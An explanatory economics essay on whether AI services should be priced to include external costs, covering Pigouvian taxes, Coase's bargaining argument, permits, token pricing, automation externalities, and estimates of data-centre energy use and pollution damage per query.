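# Whether the price of AI services should include their environmental, cultural and skill costs

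## External costs and how a price can include them

An external cost, or externality, is a cost of a transaction that falls, without compensation, on someone other than the buyer or seller. In the textbook example, a factory and its customers agree on a price, while neighbours have to wash their curtains more often because of the factory's smoke. Economists have argued for a century about when and how governments should make those who cause such costs pay for them.

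The argument now extends to AI services. Chatbots and AI programs that work on a company's software run in data centres, which use electricity, some of it from polluting power plants, and often water for cooling. Critics also point to less visible costs, saying that writing and ideas may become more alike when many people rely on the same few models, and that people who hand a task to a machine may lose the skill to do it. If outsiders bear some of these costs, the price of an AI service doesn't cover them, and people use more of it than they would if they paid the full cost.

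The private cost of a service is what its supplier spends to provide it: chips, electricity and staff. The social cost is the private cost plus the external cost. The marginal external cost is the external cost of one more unit, such as one more query. It matters most for pricing because a price affects decisions about one more unit. For example, a charge on future queries cannot undo the harm already done by building a data centre. Internalising a cost means making whoever causes it face it when deciding. Economists distinguish external costs from losses that reach others only through changed market prices (pecuniary effects) and from costs that people impose on their own future selves (internalities).

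### A worked example

Suppose a data centre sells AI jobs. Each job costs the provider $4 to run, and competition holds the price at $4. The electricity comes from gas turbines on the site, and their exhaust does $2 of harm per job to people in the next town, none of whom use the service. The social cost of a job is therefore $6. Some buyers value a job more than others do:

| Jobs | Worth of each job to its buyer | Buyer's gain at a price of $4 | Gain after subtracting the town's $2 |
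|---|---|---|---|
| First thousand | $9.50 | $5.50 | $3.50 |
| Second thousand | $8.50 | $4.50 | $2.50 |
| Third thousand | $7.50 | $3.50 | $1.50 |
| Fourth thousand | $6.50 | $2.50 | $0.50 |
| Fifth thousand | $5.50 | $1.50 | −$0.50 |
| Sixth thousand | $4.50 | $0.50 | −$1.50 |
| Seventh thousand | $3.50 | −$0.50 | −$2.50 |

At $4, buyers take 6,000 jobs. The efficient quantity is 4,000, because each additional job costs the buyer, the provider and the town more in total than it is worth. The fifth thousand jobs waste $500 and the sixth thousand waste $1,500, for a total loss of $2,000. A tax of $2 a job eliminates this loss by raising the price to $6, at which buyers take only 4,000 jobs. The tax also collects $8,000, which is transferred rather than lost.

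The town still suffers $8,000 of harm, down from $12,000. An efficient tax allows pollution that is worth its cost, which is one reason people who want the pollution to stop tend to dislike the idea. If the government overestimates the harm and sets the tax at $4, buyers take only 2,000 jobs, and another 2,000 that were worth having are lost. That wastes $2,000, the same amount as having no tax.

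The example also assumes that the price equals the private cost. A provider with few rivals might already charge $6 for a job that costs $4. Buyers would then take the efficient 4,000 jobs with no tax, and a $2 tax passed on in full would reduce use too much. If the service is free, buyers take too many jobs, including the seventh thousand, which are worth less than their private cost even before counting the cost to the town.

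### Taxes, bargains and permits

A tax equal to the marginal external cost is called a corrective or Pigouvian tax, after the English economist Arthur Pigou, who set out the reasoning in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Pigou compared an investment's return to the investor with its return to society. The two differ when someone serving a paying customer incidentally harms others and nobody can enforce compensation. His examples include game preserves whose rabbits overrun the neighbour's land and cars that wear out the roads. The state can close the gap by taxing activities with harmful side effects and subsidising those with beneficial ones.

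To set a Pigouvian tax, the government must be able to estimate the marginal external cost and to charge for something that rises and falls with the harm. Some writers had wanted a special tax on income from foreign investments, because some of those investments helped to cause wars. Pigou objected that only some of the investments did this harm, so a tax on all of them would be unsatisfactory. The same objection applies to a uniform tax on AI queries if one data centre runs on coal and another on hydropower.

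Forty years later, the British economist Ronald Coase attacked this approach in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He argued that economists who ask how to restrain the polluter have misdescribed the situation, because harm of this kind is reciprocal. Stopping the smoke spares the neighbours but hurts the factory and its customers. Coase concluded that "the problem is to avoid the more serious harm" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Resolving Disputes*, 2023).

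Coase's main illustration is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a farmer's crops. The first steer destroys $1 of crops a year, the second another $2 and the third another $3. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, adding the third steer means paying $3 more in damages, so the cattle-raiser adds it only if it brings in at least $3 more than its other costs. If the law imposes no liability, the farmer will pay up to $3 to have the herd cut from three steers to two, so keeping the third steer means turning down $3. The third steer costs its owner $3 either way, so the herd ends up the same size and the law affects only who pays whom.

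Bargaining can also lead to solutions that a tax on the cattle-raiser would not, because the victim can sometimes avoid the harm more cheaply than the person who causes it. Coase imagined a field that costs $10 a year to farm and yields $12 of crops, $3 of which a neighboring herd destroys. If the farmer plants, he gains $2 and the cattle-raiser pays him $3 in compensation. Both do better if the cattle-raiser instead pays the farmer between $2 and $3 to leave the field empty.

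All of this assumes that bargaining costs nothing, which Coase called "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. When smoke affects a large town, too many people are involved for this to work, and Coase accepted that government regulation might then do better. But regulation has costs as well, and he thought that doing nothing would often be the cheapest course. Many readers remembered only the case in which bargaining costs nothing. According to *Understanding the Problem of Social Cost*, economists were drawn to the first four sections of the article, which fill about seven and a half of its forty-four pages, and paid less attention to the rest. The later sections are the relevant ones for AI services because, although a town could conceivably bargain with the one data centre beside it, everyone harmed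 by a warmer climate cannot bargain with everyone who uses a chatbot.

Under a tradable permit scheme, the government fixes the quantity and the market sets the price, the reverse of Pigou's tax. In the example, the government would issue 4,000 permits, each good for one job. Buyers in the fifth thousand would pay at most $1.50 for a permit on top of the $4 price, and those in the fourth thousand up to $2.50, so permits would trade between $1.50 and $2.50, close to the $2 tax. The number of jobs would be the same whether the government sold the permits or gave them to the provider, but roughly $8,000 would go to the government in the first case and to the provider in the second. The scheme requires that someone can count the jobs, or preferably the emissions, and that enough firms trade permits to form a market.

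A tax and a permit scheme give different results when demand changes, and demand for AI has been growing fast. Suppose twice as many buyers are willing to pay any given price. Under the tax, the data centre runs 8,000 jobs and the harm doubles. Under the cap, it still runs 4,000 jobs, and a permit now costs about $4. If each job still does $2 of harm, the tax gives the better result, because all 8,000 jobs are worth their social cost. If the harm per job rises steeply once the town's air is bad enough, the cap is safer.

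### Efficiency, fairness and revenue

People want a charge on AI services for different reasons, which lead to different charges. If the aim is efficiency, the charge should equal the marginal external cost, and it doesn't matter where the money goes. Under the principle that the polluter should pay, a fair charge makes the polluter cover the damage, and the money should usually go to the people who suffered it. Coase's cattle example shows that the two amounts can differ. If the efficient herd size is three steers, an efficient tax is $3 a steer, the damage done by the third one. The tax raises $9, but the herd does only $6 of damage. Fairness may also require payment for past harm, which no longer affects anyone's decisions.

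Paying victims can distort their choices. Coase pointed out that if a scheme pays for trampled crops but doesn't allow a deal to stop planting, farmers will keep planting land that would be better left empty. A government that wants efficiency might therefore keep the money instead of compensating victims, which many people will find unfair.

A government that mainly wants revenue will choose yet another rate. In the worked example, a tax just under $3.50 a job raises the most, nearly $10,500, but it eliminates the fourth thousand jobs, which were worth having. Raising revenue and correcting the external cost also conflict over time. If the provider replaces its gas turbines with a clean source of power, the corrective tax has succeeded, but the efficient rate falls to zero and the lost revenue leaves a gap in the government's budget.

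### How companies price AI services

Businesses and software developers mostly pay for AI models by the token, a unit of text equal to roughly three quarters of an English word. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, charges business customers separate rates for input and output tokens, with a lower rate for input stored from earlier use.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the company's most capable model on general sale at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Google Cloud has charged $4 and $20 for Gemini 4 Argon since December 1, 2026. In late November, OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50, and the small GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50. GPT-6.2 Astra had just replaced GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's flagship.

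| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Reading 1,500 words and writing 750 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $40.00 | 5.6 cents |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | 7 cents |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4.00 | $20.00 | 2.8 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.07 cents |

The last column is a minimum because many models write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and Google Cloud, for example, bills that reasoning at the output rate. List prices also change a good deal for purely commercial reasons. The rate for Gemini 4 Argon doubled on December 1 when a promotion ended, and Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 a fifth below its predecessor. A charge of a few per cent would be hard to notice among changes of that size.

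Some AI prices already vary with place and time, which also affect how dirty the electricity is. Anthropic adds 10% for work that must run in the United States, and Google halves the price for developers who submit work in batches. Neither company presents these as environmental prices, but an environmental charge that varied by region or hour could probably use the same kind of bill.

Most individuals never see a token price because they pay a flat monthly fee or nothing. Gizmodo's *How Much Does It Really Cost to Use Claude Fable* reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's Pro plan cost $200 a month, while developers paid $30 per million output tokens for GPT-5.5. At that rate, $200 would have bought fewer than seven million tokens, or about five million words. Subscribers can ask more questions at no extra charge until they reach their plan's usage limit. Providers benefit from free tiers in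 other ways. Google gives developers free tokens on some models and uses what they submit to improve its products. Advertising can also cover the cost, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026.

### Who ends up paying

The incidence of a tax is who bears it after prices adjust, which may not be whoever sends the money to the government. In the worked example, buyers bear the whole $2 because the provider has no profit to absorb it. Suppose instead that chips are scarce and the data centre can run only 4,000 jobs. Buyers bid the price up to around $6, and the provider keeps $2 a job as profit. A $2 tax then comes out of that profit, because the provider cannot raise the price much without losing customers. The provider still runs 4,000 jobs.

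Flat plans further weaken the link between a tax and how much people use a service. If the average subscriber to a $20 monthly plan runs 500 jobs, and the provider is taxed a fifth of a cent per job, the tax comes to $1 per subscriber. The provider may absorb it to stay competitive, in which case subscribers notice nothing, or raise the fee to $21, in which case a few light users cancel. Even with the higher fee, someone who runs 5,000 jobs a month adds $10 of tax but pays only $1 more, and each additional job still costs subscribers nothing. A free tier funded by advertising has no fee to raise. When a software firm buys tokens and sells its own product by subscription, the charge per job reaches the firm but not its subscribers.

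The provider, however, pays the tax on every job, including free ones, so it has a reason to act even when its customers do not. It can tighten usage limits or send easy questions to a smaller model. Anthropic already does similar rerouting for safety reasons, sending many Fable 5.2 queries on biology and cybersecurity to less capable models. A tax on emissions, unlike a tax on each token, would also give the provider a reason to buy cleaner power or move work to a cleaner grid.

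Providers pay for the chips and electricity, so they already have a motive to save computing, and a tax would strengthen it. But using less computing per task does not always reduce the total. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promotes the new models as needing fewer output tokens for demanding tasks, "so you can get more done within your usage limits". A subscriber who takes up that offer uses as many tokens as before. A tax on the provider would at least give it a reason to lower the limits as its models became more efficient.

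## Which harms count as external costs

A harm can be serious without being an external cost, and some external costs are a poor fit for a price. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, discuss harms that range from higher power bills and lost jobs to discrimination and catastrophic risk. The argument for putting any one of these into the price of an AI service rests on five conditions:

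1. The cost falls on people outside the transaction.
2. It is a real loss, and not only a transfer through prices.
3. Those who cause it do not already pay for it.
4. Someone can estimate its marginal size in money.
5. A charge on the AI service would reduce it better than another instrument would.

A harm that fails one of these conditions may still justify a law, a subsidy or a lawsuit. Each condition is also open to objection, and some of the objections are good.

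### People outside the transaction

Everyone depends on other people, but most of that dependence is not an externality. In *Learning from the debate on externalities*, Lagueux gives the example of a customer whose welfare depends on a baker. The customer pays for the bread, so the market already accounts for this dependence. An external cost falls on people who had no part in the transaction, such as neighbours whose curtains get covered in soot.

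It is sometimes unclear who is a party to the sale of an AI service. An employer buys the software for its staff to use, or a school buys it for its pupils. Staff who dislike what the software does to their work can ask for more pay or leave. Pupils mostly can't, so they are closer to being outsiders to the sale.

The main objection to this condition is that it leaves out harm people do to themselves. Suppose an hour with a chatbot costs a user $3 in weaker skills later, and she considers only $1 of that. The $2 she overlooks is an internality. A tax of $2 an hour would correct her choice as a Pigouvian tax corrects a factory's, and many economists defend cigarette taxes partly on these grounds. But the government would have to know better than she does what she will regret, and people who lose no skill would pay the tax too. Internalities may justify a policy, but only with an added argument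 that people are making mistakes, which is not required to justify a tax on factory smoke.

### Real losses and price effects

Suppose new data centres raise the price of electricity from 10 to 11 cents per kilowatt-hour. A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year pays $100 more, and the companies that generate its power receive $100 more. If the household cuts back slightly, it gives up power it valued at between 10 and 11 cents, and the data centre that takes this power values it at 11 cents or more. The household is worse off, but society as a whole has lost nothing. This is a pecuniary effect, and a tax to prevent it would only protect one customer from another's higher bid.

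Economists took decades to settle on this rule. Pigou counted some effects through prices among his gaps between private and social returns. Later writers objected that when a growing industry bids up the price of an input, the suppliers' extra income is a rent, which, as Lagueux explains, uses up none of society's resources. Scitovsky (1954), in *Two Concepts of External Economies*, still called the idea "one of the most elusive in economic literature". For competitive markets, he confined it to direct effects that do not work through prices. According to Berta (2017), in *On the definition of externality as a missing market*, he kept a second, wider concept for industrialising countries, where an investment's profit can be a poor guide to its worth. This second concept includes effects through prices.

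Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) raised the most important objection in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*. Gains and losses from a small price change cancel out only if prices already reflect true costs. Economists already knew that monopolies, taxes and pollution can prevent that. Greenwald and Stiglitz showed that missing markets and poor information also prevent it, and that these are features of "for practical purposes, all economies". In such economies, some tax or subsidy could almost always make everyone better off.

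In one of their examples, employers know only the average quality of job applicants. A lower wage that drives away the better applicants does real damage, because it lowers the average for every employer and no applicant takes this into account when deciding whether to apply. A price change can also do damage when insurance is missing. A family might have insured itself against a jump in power prices, but if nobody sells such insurance, the jump takes money from the family just when it is short. The family and the power company might both have preferred an arrangement that limited the jump. *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete* (Lee and Zeckhauser, 1982) had made the point about insurance four years earlier.

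If accepted in full, this objection would make nearly every price change an external effect, and the condition would no longer distinguish external costs from other price effects. But the theorem shows only that some tax or subsidy would help, not that a tax on AI is the right one, and Greenwald and Stiglitz set aside the political process needed to enact it. Anyone who counts a price effect as an external cost should therefore be able to name the missing market or missing information and explain why AI use makes the problem worse.

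### Existing charges and the need for a number

If each AI job does $2 of harm and the power plant already pays $1.50 in pollution tax for that harm, only 50 cents is left for a charge on AI to cover. If the plant is under a firm cap on total emissions, the remaining harm may be close to zero, because extra emissions from one plant force cuts at another.

Critics worry that this condition gives companies an excuse, since a company can describe almost any tax it pays as payment for its harms. A reasonable test is whether the payment rises and falls with the harm. A sales tax on chatbot subscriptions fails this test, and so does a data centre's fixed annual gift to the town beside it. The gift may be fair compensation, but the data centre pays nothing more for the harm from each additional computing job.

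Critics object to the demand for an estimate in money for two reasons. The economist Lynne Kiesling, in her newsletter Knowledge Problem, criticises Pigou's approach for assuming that the government knows supply, demand and the size of the harm. People concerned about harms that are hard to measure complain that a harm without a number is in effect priced at zero, which is probably a worse estimate than a rough figure.

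A rough estimate of harm can be good enough to set a tax. In the worked example of the data centre and the town, any tax between 50 cents and $3.50 a job would have wasted less than no tax, though a tax above $4 would have wasted more. But if researchers cannot say whether a query does a tenth of a cent of harm or ten cents, any charge is close to a guess.

Estimates of value are especially scarce for public goods. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) defines these as goods that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from using. Clean air is a public good, and so is much shared knowledge. Since nobody buys clean air, no market price shows what it is worth, and the people who benefit from it have little reason to reveal what they would pay.

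Public goods also raise the question of what baseline to measure harm from. Someone who pollutes the air damages a public good, while someone who stops publishing research no longer adds to one. Pigou's reasoning supports taxing the polluter and subsidizing researchers who keep publishing. A $10 tax on stopping would give a researcher the same incentive as a $10 subsidy for continuing, but the public pays for the subsidy, while a researcher who stops pays the tax. Coase's point that harm is reciprocal applies here, and economics alone doesn't settle who should pay.

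### When a charge is the wrong remedy

James Buchanan and Craig Stubblebine argued in *Externality* (1962) that "there is not a prima facie case for intervention in all cases" where an external effect exists. Kiesling illustrates their argument with a keen gardener whose flowers delight the neighbours. A neighbour might offer her $20 in thanks. If she would plant more flowers for $20, there is an unused gain from trade, and Buchanan and Stubblebine call the effect Pareto-relevant. If she already has as many flowers as she wants and $20 would not change her mind, the payment only moves money from the neighbour to her, and the effect needs no correction.

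In the worked example, the harm the town still suffers after the efficient tax needs no correction either. A charge on an AI service improves efficiency only to the extent that it leads users to use the service less or providers to run it more cleanly.

Even when a harm needs correcting, a charge on AI may be a clumsy way to correct it. A tax on a power plant's exhaust targets the harm directly, and it also covers the exhaust from making steel. The usual reply is that a more direct tax or rule may not be available. Faivre and Cen point out that the US Congress can pass major tax legislation by a simple majority, while opponents in the Senate can often block other bills unless a larger majority supports them. A second-best tax that can pass might then be preferable to an ideal rule that can't. This reply is reasonable as long as the tax tracks the harm reasonably well. Otherwise it has the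 fault that Pigou found in a tax on all foreign investment.

### Four short cases

**A neighbour's higher power bill.** The utility AEP Ohio told households to expect a $27 increase in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres, as Faivre and Cen report. An increase like this can combine a transfer with an external cost. If the price of power rises because demand has grown, the extra money goes to power producers, which is a pecuniary effect. If the utility builds new lines for a data centre and spreads the expense over everyone's bills, the lines use up steel and labour that the data centre doesn't pay for, so the data centre has reason to ask for more capacity than is worth building. The expense of the lines meets the first three conditions, and engineers can estimate it. It may not meet the last condition, because the regulator can charge the data centre for the lines.

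A user who forgets how to write because she relies on an AI service bears the loss herself, and she chose to use the service. If she would rather have the free time than the skill, nothing has gone wrong. If she will regret it, the loss is an internality, a cost she imposes on herself without fully taking it into account. Her weaker writing may inconvenience an employer, but the employer can pay her less, which shifts the cost back to her. A setting that prompts her to write a first draft herself would target the problem more precisely than a tax on everyone's queries.

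Suppose training a junior creates $80,000 of value over a career, but half of it goes to later employers. The junior's routine work used to cover most of the cost of training, so the firm paid a net $30,000. It trained juniors because it kept $40,000 of the value. AI now does the routine work for less, which raises the firm's net cost to $50,000 per junior. The firm stops training them, although training each one would still create $30,000 more value than it costs.

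In principle the junior could close the gap by accepting lower pay now in return for higher pay later. Many young people can't afford to, and few lenders will accept a future career as security. So this case has an identifiable missing market, as Greenwald and Stiglitz's exception requires. Of the four cases, it is the most promising candidate for an external cost. But a training subsidy of a little over $10,000 would change the firm's decision, while a tax on AI would also fall on firms that use AI and still train juniors.

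Essays written with AI may resemble each other, even if each is better than its author would have managed alone. Any loss falls on readers, who encounter fewer unusual ideas, and on later writers, who have less to build on. Because variety is a public good, this loss could be a real external cost that nobody currently pays for. The market may correct some of it, because unusual writing can attract more attention as it becomes scarcer. Nobody has a convincing figure for what remains, and a charge per token would give AI companies no reason to make their models' output more varied.

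### Lost jobs and the "AI Layoff Trap"

When a firm replaces a worker with AI, the worker's loss looks like a pecuniary effect, since the firm is responding to a lower price for AI. But Faivre and Cen cite a 2026 model by Falk and Tsoukalas, the "AI Layoff Trap", in which layoffs also impose an external cost on other firms. Workers in the model are also customers, so a firm that replaces them reduces demand for other firms' products.

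In a hypothetical example, ten identical firms share a market equally. A task costs $100 if a person does it and $70 if AI does it, so automating saves $30. The displaced worker makes up half of the lost pay elsewhere and ends up with $50 less. Workers spend 80% of their income on this industry's products, so the industry loses $40 in sales. The firm that automated bears only a tenth of that loss, or $4, so it gains $26 overall, while its nine rivals lose $36 between them.

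Every firm faces the same choice, so all ten automate. Each saves $30 per task but loses $40 in sales, which leaves it $10 worse off than if none had automated. A firm that held back while the others automated would lose $36. In this prisoner's dilemma, each firm does better by automating whatever its rivals do, even if every manager understands the problem.

In general, if *w* is the wage for a task, *η* the share of lost pay that workers recover and *λ* the share of income they spend in the industry, each automated task destroys demand of

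ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

If automating a task reduces demand by ℓ, each of *N* firms ignores the share of that loss that falls on the others. The corrective tax per automated task equals that share, ℓ(1 − 1/N), or $36 in the example. It turns a firm's gain of $26 into a loss of $10, so no firm automates. When AI saves more than the demand it destroys, and further tasks become harder to automate, the same tax reduces automation without ending it. The distortion is worst in industries with many competitors, while a monopolist needs no tax because it bears the whole loss itself.

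Falk and Tsoukalas compare this tax with other remedies and conclude that only the tax fully corrects the problem. A universal basic income raises everyone's spending by a fixed amount but leaves the $26 gain from automating unchanged. A 25% tax on profits reduces that gain to $19.50, so firms still profit from automating. Giving workers a share of profits returns only some of that money to the industry, because workers don't spend all of it there. Falling wages narrow the gap between private and collective interest without closing it. An agreement among five of the ten firms would make each member take into account $20 of the $40 loss, but each would gain by breaking the agreement.

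The word "only" is too strong. Retraining narrows the gap, and in the model it closes it if displaced workers recover all their lost pay. The comparison also leaves out a subsidy for keeping a task with a person. A subsidy of $36 per task would discourage automation as much as a $36 tax does, though someone would have to fund it.

The lost sales may be only partly a real loss. In the basic model, AI and people produce the same amount, and firms sell all of it at whatever price customers' spending will support. When spending falls, prices fall, so some of the firms' lost revenue should go to the remaining buyers as lower prices. By the usual rule, that part is a transfer. The model adds up wages and profits in money, and Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that this understates what customers gain when better AI lowers prices. The real loss is clearer if displaced workers sit idle, because the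 economy then loses the work they could have done. Whether they sit idle depends on how well wages, prices and government policy adjust, most of which the model leaves out.

*Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) includes more of that adjustment. In its model, too, firms ignore how their automation affects other firms' sales. Automation shifts income from workers, who spend nearly everything they earn, to owners of capital, who save more, and wages adjust slowly. This can cause a slump if the central bank does nothing. If the central bank keeps the economy at full employment, the same automation produces a boom, and workers' consumption eventually rises even though their share of income has fallen.

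Fornaro and Wolf expect the central bank to have trouble doing this alone. At first, full employment requires lower real wages, and because nominal wages are slow to fall, prices have to rise instead. Later, demand may be so weak that the bank would need interest rates below zero. They therefore favour employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes, which support workers' incomes and hold down inflation. They say they are not predicting a slump. Their analysis is a reason to doubt that an automation tax is the only remedy, although in both models a firm's decision to automate can hurt other firms.

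Whether automation imposes an external cost or a benefit, and how large it is, depends on how much income displaced workers recover. If they end up in better-paid jobs, demand rises and each firm captures only part of the benefit, so the model implies that automation should be subsidised. Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely because displaced workers have suffered lasting losses in the past. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully making up for those lost to AI. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford University's economic policy institute, describes the effects on jobs so far as more nuanced than a "jobs apocalypse", with some evidence of weaker demand for young white-collar workers. Falk and Tsoukalas present the trap as a vulnerability, not a crisis already under way.

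Even if the trap is real, the tax that corrects it falls on each task that a firm takes away from a person. A charge on AI services would be a crude substitute. An accountant who uses a chatbot to check her own figures would pay it despite displacing nobody, while a firm that replaced its cashiers with self-service tills that do not use AI would not.

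## Carbon emissions and air pollution from the electricity AI uses

Pollution from power plants is the harm attributed to AI that most resembles factory smoke. Most of the people who breathe the exhaust or will live in a warmer climate have no part in the sale, and their loss is a real loss rather than a transfer, so pollution meets the first two conditions. It is harder to say how much polluters already pay, how much damage one more query does, and whether a charge on AI would reduce that damage better than other measures.

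The IEA, an intergovernmental energy agency, estimates in *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025. It projects that they will use 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand. These figures include data centres used for purposes other than AI, such as storing photographs and running websites. Consumption by AI-focused data centres is growing faster. It rose 50% in 2025, and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030. Emissions from powering all data centres would double to about 350 million tonnes a year by 2035, or 2% of the power sector's total.

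### Energy per query

Google measured its own machines in use and found that the median text prompt to the Gemini app in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), as much as a television uses in about nine seconds (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*). This figure covers the AI chips, the processors and memory that support them, spare machines kept ready for busy periods, and overheads such as cooling. It excludes model training, networks outside Google's control and the user's device. Counting only the AI chips while they are working gives 0.10 Wh, according to *How much energy does Google's AI use?* (Vahdat and Dean, 2025).

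In *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, Microsoft researchers Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025) instead simulated large open models running on servers with Nvidia H100 chips. They calculated the energy per token by dividing the power of a whole server, plus cooling and other site overheads, by the number of tokens it generates per second for all its users. A server that draws 8.4 kilowatts, including these overheads, and generates 2,300 tokens a second uses about 0.3 Wh for a 300-token answer. Across 10,000 random combinations of answer length, power and overhead, the median was 0.31 Wh per answer, and half of the results lay between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. For long reasoning, with a median output of 5,000 tokens, the median was 3.91 Wh. The version later published in the journal *Joule* keeps the 0.31 Wh figure.

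Multiplying the median energy per query by the number of queries underestimates total electricity use. Oviedo and colleagues calculate that a billion ordinary queries a day would need 0.7 million kilowatt-hours, or 0.7 Wh each, which is more than twice the median. The average is higher because a minority of answers are long and because the total includes idle capacity and networking. If one query in ten is a long reasoning query, the daily total rises to 1.7 million kilowatt-hours.

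Agents use much more electricity, and the estimates for them are much less certain. An agent calls the model repeatedly, and each call processes the accumulated conversation. Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Stored text that the model reread made up 95% of the tokens. A common estimation method, which counts only output tokens, gives about 10 kWh for the engineer's 752 tasks, or 13 Wh per task. A method that also counts the rereading gives 248 kWh, or 330 Wh per task. Nobody has checked either method against a meter for conversations this long, and Vartziotis and colleagues place the higher figure towards the top of the plausible range.

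In *Where Does the Energy Go?*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) metered a two-chip server while it ran 50 software tasks with a fairly small open model. Each task used about 830 Wh. But the server worked on one task at a time, while a commercial service shares its chips among many users. When the same server answered many chats at once, it used 63 times less energy per output token. At that efficiency, a task's output would have taken about 13 Wh, though real agents probably can't get that low because they have to reread long conversations and wait for tools.

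Estimates of AI's energy use go out of date quickly. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy used by Google's median prompt fell by a factor of 33 in a year, while the IEA notes that agents and video generation can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text query. A fixed charge per query would soon be too high for some queries and too low for others, whereas a charge on electricity or emissions would adjust automatically.

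### The damage from a kilowatt-hour

The most detailed monetary estimate of the damage is in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* by Muller (2026), an economist at Carnegie Mellon University. He starts with about 2,800 operating data centres. To estimate each one's annual electricity use, he multiplies the power of its computing equipment by a factor for cooling and other overheads, the number of hours in a year, and the share of capacity in use, which he sets at 55%. For example, a data centre with 10 megawatts of equipment and an overhead factor of 1.3 would use about 62,600 megawatt-hours (MWh) a year.

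Muller then assigns each data centre to a region of the electricity grid. He divides the emissions of all the region's power plants by all the electricity they generate, including nuclear and wind power, and multiplies the result by the data centre's consumption.

For local air pollution, he uses a model called AP4. It estimates how sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and other pollutants turn into fine particles and how much these particles add to the air in each county. For each age group in a county, the number of deaths due to the particles is

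deaths = population × usual death rate × (1 − e^(−β × ΔPM)),

where ΔPM is the added concentration of fine particles and β, which comes from long-running health studies, measures how steeply the risk of death rises with it. If the bracket comes to 0.0005 in a county where 10,000 people die each year, the particles account for five of those deaths.

Muller values each death at about $10 million, the "value of a statistical life". This figure is based on the price people put on small risks of dying, which economists infer from surveys and from the extra pay workers get in dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

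For greenhouse gases, he multiplies the tonnes emitted by the social cost of carbon, the estimated present value of the damage that one more tonne of carbon dioxide will do. His main figure is about $190 a tonne, which the US government published in 2023.

The sum of the two kinds of damage is the gross external damages. For 2025 Muller gets $24.6 billion on 251 TWh, or 9.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Greenhouse gases account for $20.0 billion of this, about 80%, and local air pollution for the other $4.6 billion. He also varied his assumptions one at a time:

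| Assumption | Total damage | Damage per kWh | Damage from a 0.31 Wh query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | $24.6 billion | 9.8 cents | 0.0030 cents |
| Carbon at $50 a tonne | $9.9 billion | 3.9 cents | 0.0012 cents |
| Particles more deadly | $30.7 billion | 12.2 cents | 0.0038 cents |
| Data centres run at 75% of capacity | $33.6 billion | 9.8 cents | 0.0030 cents |

Uncertainty about how busy data centres are hardly matters for setting a charge, because busier data centres raise the total damage but not the damage per kilowatt-hour. The value placed on carbon and the data centre's location matter a great deal. Muller finds damage of 6.6 cents per kilowatt-hour in Oregon and 15.2 cents in Iowa.

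Most of the $24.6 billion comes from uses other than AI. Cryptocurrency mining alone causes about a fifth of it. Based on an earlier report, Muller assumes that AI uses 15% of data centre electricity, which gives 38 TWh and $3.7 billion. He calls this calculation provisional, and the share has probably risen since because AI-focused data centres are growing fast.

The $4.6 billion figure for local pollution may be too low. At $10 million a death, it corresponds to about 460 deaths a year, all from fine particles. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand*, simulated which power plants served data centres in 2023, when demand was smaller. They estimated 513 deaths a year from fine particles and another 137 from ozone. Neither count includes non-fatal illness.

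### From kilowatt-hours to queries

At 9.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the damage from each task is its energy use multiplied by a constant:

| Task | Energy | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 Wh | 0.002 cents |
| Typical query, large model | 0.31 Wh | 0.003 cents |
| Long reasoning query | 3.91 Wh | 0.04 cents |
| Coding-agent task, low estimate | 13 Wh | 0.13 cents |
| Coding-agent task, high estimate | 330 Wh | 3.2 cents |
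| Coding-agent task on an unshared server | 830 Wh | 8.1 cents |

These amounts are small compared with the price of the tokens. The typical query in the simulation by Oviedo and colleagues has 500 tokens of input and 300 of output, and would cost 1.6 cents on Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic has not disclosed Fable's energy use, but if it is similar to that of the simulated models, a charge equal to the damage would add 0.2% to the price of either a typical query or a long reasoning query. The typical query costs only 0.02 cents on a cheap model such as GPT-6 Luna, so the charge would add 3% or 4% if Luna uses as much energy as the smaller open models in the simulation.

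The charge might be noticeable for agent tasks. At Fable's list prices, the output and newly processed text in the engineer's Claude Code work would cost about 70 cents per task, before any fee for rereading stored text. The damage is 0.2% to 5% of that, depending on which energy estimate is right.

American businesses paid an average of 13.4 cents per kilowatt-hour for electricity in 2025, so a charge of 9.8 cents would raise their electricity costs by almost three quarters. Muller points out that in six of the ten states where data centres do the most damage, the damage per kilowatt-hour exceeds the average commercial price of electricity. AI users would barely notice the charge because electricity is such a small part of what they pay for. At the average price, a 0.31 Wh query uses 0.004 cents' worth of electricity.

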